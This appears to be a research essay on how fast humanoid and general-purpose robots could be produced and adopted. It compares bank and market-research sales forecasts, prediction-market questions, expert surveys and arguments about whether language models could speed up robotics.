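A demand shock requires buyers who know how to use the robots, and industrial arms spread slowly. The first one started work at a General Motors plant in 1961. By 2025 factories had 5 million in operation, double the number about seven years earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a report by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). The world average is 152 robots per 10,000 factory employees, and Germany, one of the most automated countries, has only 469. IFR expects yearly installations to rise from just over 600,000 in 2025 to 806,000 in 2029, or less than 8% a year.

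Robot arms halved in price between 1990 and 2005, so price does not explain this pace. An arm also needs an engineer to program it, a protected space and a product that stays the same for years, so factories buy most of their arms when they build or refit production lines. Installations in Brazil rose 38% in 2025, probably because Chinese carmakers were investing there, while installations in Japan fell 19%. In China, electronics, cars and metalworking took 72% of new arms, according to figures in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

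General-purpose robots should spread faster, because buyers shouldn't have to rebuild the workplace for them. Sales of professional service robots, most of which move around among people or goods, grew by 24% in 2025. But BMW had to add barriers and improve its network for one Figure robot, and companies want to test a robot for months before they order hundreds.

Denain and Rivière's clearly achievable and plausible ranges imply that makers would deliver roughly 2 to 7.5 million humanoids in the three years after the shock. If each did the work of two people, 7.5 million humanoids would replace 15 million workers, well under 1% of the billions who do physical work. Yet installing 10 million humanoids a year would be about 16 times the rate at which factories install robot arms today.

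Slow buyers would also delay production, because McKinsey expects suppliers to invest in special tooling only when they can count on several years of orders. If customers spent two years on pilots before placing large orders, production would reach the scenario's levels at the end of 2032 instead of 2030.

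## What do current forecasts say, and what do they assume?

Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots factories could make if robots became useful at the end of 2027, but not whether that would happen. Other forecasters do predict what will happen, with dates and numbers. Bank analysts and market-research firms project sales, forecasting sites and survey panels collect judgements, and founders and roboticists base their forecasts on what they think limits robots. These groups rarely forecast the same thing. For example, an analyst can be right about how many humanoids companies will sell in 2030 without knowing whether any of those robots will be able to cook a meal.

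### Sales forecasts and their revisions

Goldman Sachs has raised its forecast for humanoid robots twice. Its *Humanoid Robots* first estimated a market of at least $6 billion within 10 to 15 years. In January 2024, it raised this to $38 billion and 1.4 million robots a year by 2035, citing a 40% fall in the bill of materials (Goldman Sachs, 2024). In August 2026, it raised the 2035 forecast to $138 billion and 6.5 million robots, as 龙 describes in *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍，电商仓库和汽车生产线最快应用*.

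| Year | Humanoids sold, old forecast | Humanoids sold, August 2026 forecast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 51,000 | 75,000 | 1.5 |
| 2030 | 256,000 | 890,000 | 3.5 |
| 2035 | 1.4 million | 6.5 million | 4.6 |

Strong sales in 2026 explain only a small part of the change. If Goldman had corrected the 2026 figure and kept its old growth rates, its forecast for 2035 would have risen to about 2.1 million. The rest of the change comes from faster expected growth, especially between 2026 and 2030, when Goldman now expects sales to grow 86% a year instead of 50%.

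The first forecast also included a "blue-sky" case of $154 billion by 2035, which assumed that companies would overcome every hurdle in design, usefulness, technology, price and public acceptance. Goldman's ordinary forecast is now 90% of that figure. Companies have made progress on price, but a robot that finishes only 56% of chores in unfamiliar homes still falls short on technology.

Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of China's 2026 humanoid shipments from 14,000 to 28,000, and in late June to 50,000, because the industry was moving from demonstrations to commercial use faster than the bank had expected, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). Even the lowest count of worldwide shipments in the first half of the year, nearly all by Chinese makers, was above the full-year January forecast. The 50,000 forecast looks about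 right, since Counterpoint counted 38,000 shipments worldwide by the end of September.

Most of those robots, however, went to entertainment, research and data collection, so the revisions mainly reflect demand for humanoids for what they can already do. Morgan Stanley's own Adam Jonas, an analyst with a reputation for optimism, expects a general-purpose humanoid for household chores to take about another decade, according to the forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. His forecast concerns ability rather than sales, so the two forecasts are compatible.

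Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million humanoids a year by 2030 (Fortune, 2026), while Smart Analytics Global forecasts 500,000 (TechRepublic, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*). Interact Analysis has the lowest long-range forecast, $15 billion in revenue by 2035 (*Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035*, 2026), and Roland Berger has the highest for that year (*Humanoid robots 2026*, 2026). Berg Insight, a market-research firm, forecasts annual shipments of 26 million by 2040 (AZoRobotics, *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040*, 2026).

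| Forecaster and date | Humanoids a year | Year | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, June 2026 | 50,000 (China only) | 2026 | Commercial use keeps spreading |
| Smart Analytics Global, 2026 | 500,000 | 2030 | Workplaces become the main buyers |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | 890,000 | 2030 | Warehouses buy first, then car plants |
| Bank of America, March 2026 | 1.2 million | 2030 | Industry buys long before households |
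| Interact Analysis, May 2026 | just over 700,000 | 2035 | Strong growth waits until the 2030s |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | 6.5 million | 2035 | Large-scale use begins in 2030–35 |
| Roland Berger, 2026 | about 10 to 30 million | 2035 | An advanced robot costs $2 an hour to run |
| Berg Insight, September 2026 | 26 million | 2040 | Sales grow 64% a year throughout |

Berg Insight forecasts growth of 63.7% a year to 2040, starting from 16,000 robots in 2026. The starting year looks like a misprint. Makers had passed 16,000 by the middle of 2026, and the growth rate fits fifteen years of growth rather than fourteen, so the 16,000 is probably the figure for 2025. The error hardly affects the 2040 forecast, which depends on sustaining that growth for fifteen years.

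Roland Berger's figure of $2 an hour is the most demanding assumption in the table. A $25,000 robot that works for 12,000 hours costs about $2.10 an hour before maintenance and supervision. In the earlier illustration, supervision alone cost $7.50 an hour per robot, with one person supervising four robots. Roland Berger also says that robots need another five to ten years to handle open-ended environments, and that advanced hands last less than a year in volume use. Even its lower forecast implies that companies will sell twice as many humanoids in 2035 as there are industrial arms working in factories worldwide today.

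Roland Berger's optimistic revenue forecast of $750 billion is also hard to reconcile with its prices. Its totals for parts imply 15 million advanced robots and 15 million small ones in 2035. Even at the top of its price ranges, $30,000 for an advanced robot and $10,000 for a small one, these would bring in $600 billion.

Many of these forecasters earn money when people are interested in robots. Goldman's 2024 report carries the bank's standard warning that it may have a conflict of interest, and its 2026 report gave clients a list of companies likely to benefit. Consultancies sell advice on entering the market, and research firms sell the full reports behind their headline forecasts. This does not make the numbers wrong. Interact Analysis also sells reports, and its forecast is far below its rivals'. Goldman was not simply following the stock market either, because an index of Chinese humanoid-robot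 shares had been falling since its September 2025 peak when the bank raised its forecast.

Bank of America's report cites Counterpoint's projection that warehouses, car plants and other factories will account for 72% of humanoid installations by 2027. Counterpoint estimates that factories and warehouses took about 18% of shipments in the first half of 2026. If their share is still below a third at the end of 2027, the forecasts that depend on industrial buyers will look doubtful, even if total sales are high.

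### Why two forecasts for 2035 differ ninefold

Goldman Sachs and Interact Analysis forecast the same quantity for the same year, but Goldman Sachs expects 6.5 million humanoids and Interact Analysis just over 700,000. They could be making different assumptions about when robots become capable, what they cost, how many factories can make, or how fast customers buy them.

Both forecasts imply an average price of about $21,000 per unit (revenue divided by units), so cost explains none of the difference between them. Berg Insight's forecast for 2040 implies the same price, and Bain's for 2035 implies a similar one.

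Production limits do little to explain Goldman's forecast of 890,000 humanoids in 2030. Denain and Rivière think reducer makers could supply enough parts for 1.5 to 3 million by then without any demand shock.

Forecasters also seem to expect capable robots at similar times. Goldman expects trials in factories and shops in 2027–29 and large-scale use in 2030–35, according to 金融界's *高盛预计具身智能2030至2035年迎大规模商业化拐点，2035年全球出货量近648万台* (2026). Interact Analysis expects strong growth during the 2030s, according to Robotics 24/7's *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15 billion by 2035*.

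The remaining assumption is how quickly buyers will adopt humanoids. Sales would have to grow from 75,000 robots in 2026 by 64% a year for nine years to meet Goldman's forecast, and by 28% a year to meet Interact Analysis's. Sales of professional service robots grew 24% in 2025. Interact Analysis therefore expects humanoids to spread a little faster than existing service robots, and Goldman expects them to spread much faster. The illustrative table changes one assumption in Goldman's forecast at a time.

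| Change to Goldman's forecast | Humanoids sold in 2035 |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5 million |
| The whole path comes two years later | 2.9 million |
| Sales grow only 24% a year after 2030 | 2.6 million |
| Both of these changes | 1.7 million |
| Sales grow only 24% a year from 2026 | 520,000 |

If robots became capable late enough, sales would fall short by as much as if customers were slow to adopt them. Goldman's path passes 700,000 robots a year between 2029 and 2030, so delaying it by a little over five years would produce Interact Analysis's figure. A forecaster cannot tell from sales totals alone which of the two happened. Interact Analysis gives a reason to expect slow adoption. Today's demand comes from small deployments, subsidies and partnerships, and none of these shows that a customer would save money by buying a thousand robots.

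### Prediction questions

Epoch AI released a set of robotics questions with Metaculus, a site that combines volunteers' forecasts. As of 5 December 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected general-purpose robots to be able to build a small house on their own by August 2032. They gave an 80% chance that some organisation or state would launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. They also expected Chinese makers to supply 67% of the world's precision reducers by the end of 2030. Only 11 to 31 people had answered each of these questions, so a few new forecasts could change the estimates substantially.

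In June, 19 forecasters on the related Metaculus question *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* gave a combined estimate of August 2030. In February, robots could not yet reliably connect the cables inside a PC. The forecasters therefore expect robots to go from failing at this step to building a whole PC in about four years, and to build a house two years after that. This timetable is fast, though less extreme than the founders' dates.

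Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that somebody will sell a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video for less than $20,000 before 2030 at 42% in October 2025 and 74% by July 2026 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*). Such an estimate can rise without a comparable change in ability. The reasons listed for a higher estimate include better research on learning from video, but also that many robots already cost less than $20,000 and that it is uncertain how strictly Metaculus will apply the criteria. Unitree's R1 met the price condition years early, so the answer now depends on how much a robot has to learn before it counts as general-purpose.

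Forecasts of what robots will be able to do have later dates and wider ranges. In October 2025, 53 forecasters estimated that a reliable general household robot would arrive in August 2032, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038 (Metaculus, 2024). Their estimate for a robot that can change a diaper was July 2041. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, the estimated chance of a reliable household robot before 2030 fell from 67% in January 2025 to 49% in December 2025. Traders in that market, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, argued about whether the robot had to be on sale to the public. All these estimates predate Figure's test in 30 unfamiliar homes.

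Some of the forecasts contradict each other. In Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), 23 forecasters expected, as of October 2025, that 3.47 million humanoids would be sold for domestic tasks before 2031. Goldman's forecast adds up to about 1.8 million for all purposes from 2026 to 2030, and Fortune's account of the Bank of America report places household humanoids in the 2040s. At least one of these forecasts must be far off, and the Metaculus estimate has the least support because households have bought almost no humanoids so far.

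### Surveys

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and skilled forecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the panel's experts gave 2050 as their median date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century. The definition requires an AI system to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The definition does not cover robots, so 2050 is not a forecast for general-purpose robots. Robots that do many ordinary chores could come earlier, since they would not need to match the best lawyers and engineers.

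The panel has also been too cautious about software. Its median expert expected the best AI model at the end of 2026 to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a model had already reached 3.1 hours. That is a reason to move the panel's dates for AI earlier, but a weak reason to move its dates for robots, which depend on things that progress more slowly than software.

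In an older survey, from 2020 and 2021, experts estimated that 47% of the time people spend washing dishes could be automated within ten years. *Robots could soon be able to take care of these household tasks* (The Star, 2023) almost certainly draws on the same survey. It gives 46.8% for dishes, 46% for cooking and 39% across 17 household tasks, but presents these as the shares of experts who thought robots would do each chore by 2033. The survey asked about shares of time, and ten years from the survey is 2030 or 2031. By late 2026, robots had taken over almost none of this work in ordinary homes.

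Surveys of people in robotics rarely include a question about when general-purpose robots will work. *IEEE survey sheds light on how AI and humanoids will affect robotics* (Wessling, 2025) reports on a survey that covered only the year ahead. *The Pragmatic Robotics Boom* (Healy, 2026) describes a survey in which the investment firm Cathay Innovation asked 135 investors, founders and operators about the next decade. Most of these respondents gain if others believe in robots. Goldman surveyed executives at possible customers, and about 40% expected general-purpose robots to automate at least a tenth of their workflows within three to five years. These executives know their own budgets but have no special knowledge of when the robots will work.

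### Arguments from what holds robots back

Company founders usually give the earliest dates. Musk aims to sell Optimus to the public by the end of 2027, though he has warned that the rollout will be "agonizingly slow", according to Fortune. In October 2025 Metaculus forecasters expected US consumers to wait until May 2029, and gave Tesla an 18% chance of mass-producing humanoids by the end of 2027. Rene Haas, who runs the chip designer Arm, thinks AI-driven machines will automate large parts of factory work within five to ten years. Founders reason that the robot's body is nearly good enough and that better software can spread to every robot at once. They also need investors and customers now, and the record of driverless cars shows that missing a date does founders little harm.

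Roboticists who expect decades usually doubt the second half of that argument. Brooks says that making something work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers, and that supply chains, deployments and customer support do not grow by themselves. He thinks large economic effects will come later still. Some consultants who work with industrial customers doubt instead that robots will be fully general. In McKinsey's *The age of thinking machines*, Ani Kelkar expects robots in homes and hospitals but not truly general-purpose ones, and Zina Cole expects machines that can each do a family of tasks. If they are right, many robots could be in use by 2040 without the founders' prediction coming true.

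*How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate in Asterisk, separates robot control from hardware. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, says that if AI becomes good enough to operate today's robot bodies, the remaining question is how many robots the world needs, since makers already build about 10,000 a year and output is growing. Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, replies that today's humanoids are nowhere near people in handling objects. Cotra accepts that the bodies might be inadequate, for example because their thumbs are clumsy or they lack a sense of touch. The two could therefore agree about AI progress and still differ by many years in their robot forecasts.

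### Could language models speed up robotics?

Almost all these forecasts extrapolate from how robots are built now. Amelia Michael thinks language models could change that. She grants that better chatbots have done little for robots so far. Developers use small vision-language models, with 3 billion parameters in Physical Intelligence's π0 and 7 billion in Figure's Helix. But she argues that the most advanced models, once capable enough, might control robots directly, build much better simulations, extract movements from existing video or invent better training methods. None of these would necessarily require much new robot data. Progress could then jump, and forecasts that extend the scaling curves for recorded data would be too pessimistic.

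The tests by Leet and colleagues and by Anthropic provide little support for direct control by language models. Michael thinks language models will probably learn to direct smaller policies before they can control a humanoid's balance themselves. Companies are already trying this. Figure connected its robots to OpenAI's models, and Musk has described his company's Grok model as the future conductor of Optimus, according to Epoch AI. A start-up called Waddle Labs lets coding agents write control programs or call a robot policy when they need one. A language model in this role can put known skills in a sensible order, but it cannot supply a skill that the policy lacks.

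The evidence is strongest for simulation because AI agents already do some of the work. Agents built simulated tasks for Zhang and colleagues, and policies trained on them with help from a video model did at least as well as policies trained on teleoperated recordings. Language models can also write the rewards for trial-and-error learning. In Eureka, a 2023 system from Nvidia and university researchers, GPT-4 wrote reward programs and revised them based on the training results. Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. A successor taught a real four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball.

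These results do not show that agents can solve the main problem with simulation. Zhang and colleagues did not test tight fits, and balancing on a ball is closer to walking than to handling objects. A better reward also cannot correct a simulator that gets the friction wrong. Michael's argument depends on a model being able to infer how real objects slide, bend and jam, and no agent has demonstrated this yet.

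The cost saving is also modest. Even if the coding agents had been free, the first hour of Zhang and colleagues' data would have cost $81 instead of $107. Cheaper computing would lower the price of simulated data more than better coding agents would.

Existing video offers the largest potential gain. By Goldberg's estimate, YouTube alone holds about 300 million hours, several hundred times the largest collection of first-person recordings. An hour of web video is far less useful for training a robot than an hour of glove recordings, but a model that could recover finger movements accurately from ordinary footage would close much of that gap. The model would also have to estimate forces from how objects bend and move, which is hard when the hand hides the object. Figure has trained a navigation skill on human video without any robot demonstrations, but Michael points out that the video appears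 to have been custom-made and that the robot's balance and movement still came from teleoperation and simulation.

New training methods are the hardest route to assess, and Michael gives the main evidence against her own view. Coding agents are very useful in neighbouring fields but have not yet sped up robotics dramatically, which might mean that robotics cannot advance much without more real-world data. A less discouraging explanation is that robotics teams spend much of their time collecting recordings and running trials on physical robots, and better code does not shorten either. If these took half of a project's time, for example, a coding agent that did everything else instantly would only double the team's speed. In that case, agents could be a real help and still have no dramatic effect until simulation becomes good enough to replace most of the trials.

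Michael expects little effect below the threshold, so the lack of a jump so far also fits her argument. This makes the argument hard to refute and the timing of any jump hard to predict. An early sign would be a policy that trained only in simulations built by agents and then plugged unfamiliar connectors into real machines, because that would show that the agents had simulated contact and friction accurately. Michael also thinks companies might make robots very capable first in the ordinary way, by training larger policies on more recordings, in which case help from language models would come too late to matter much.
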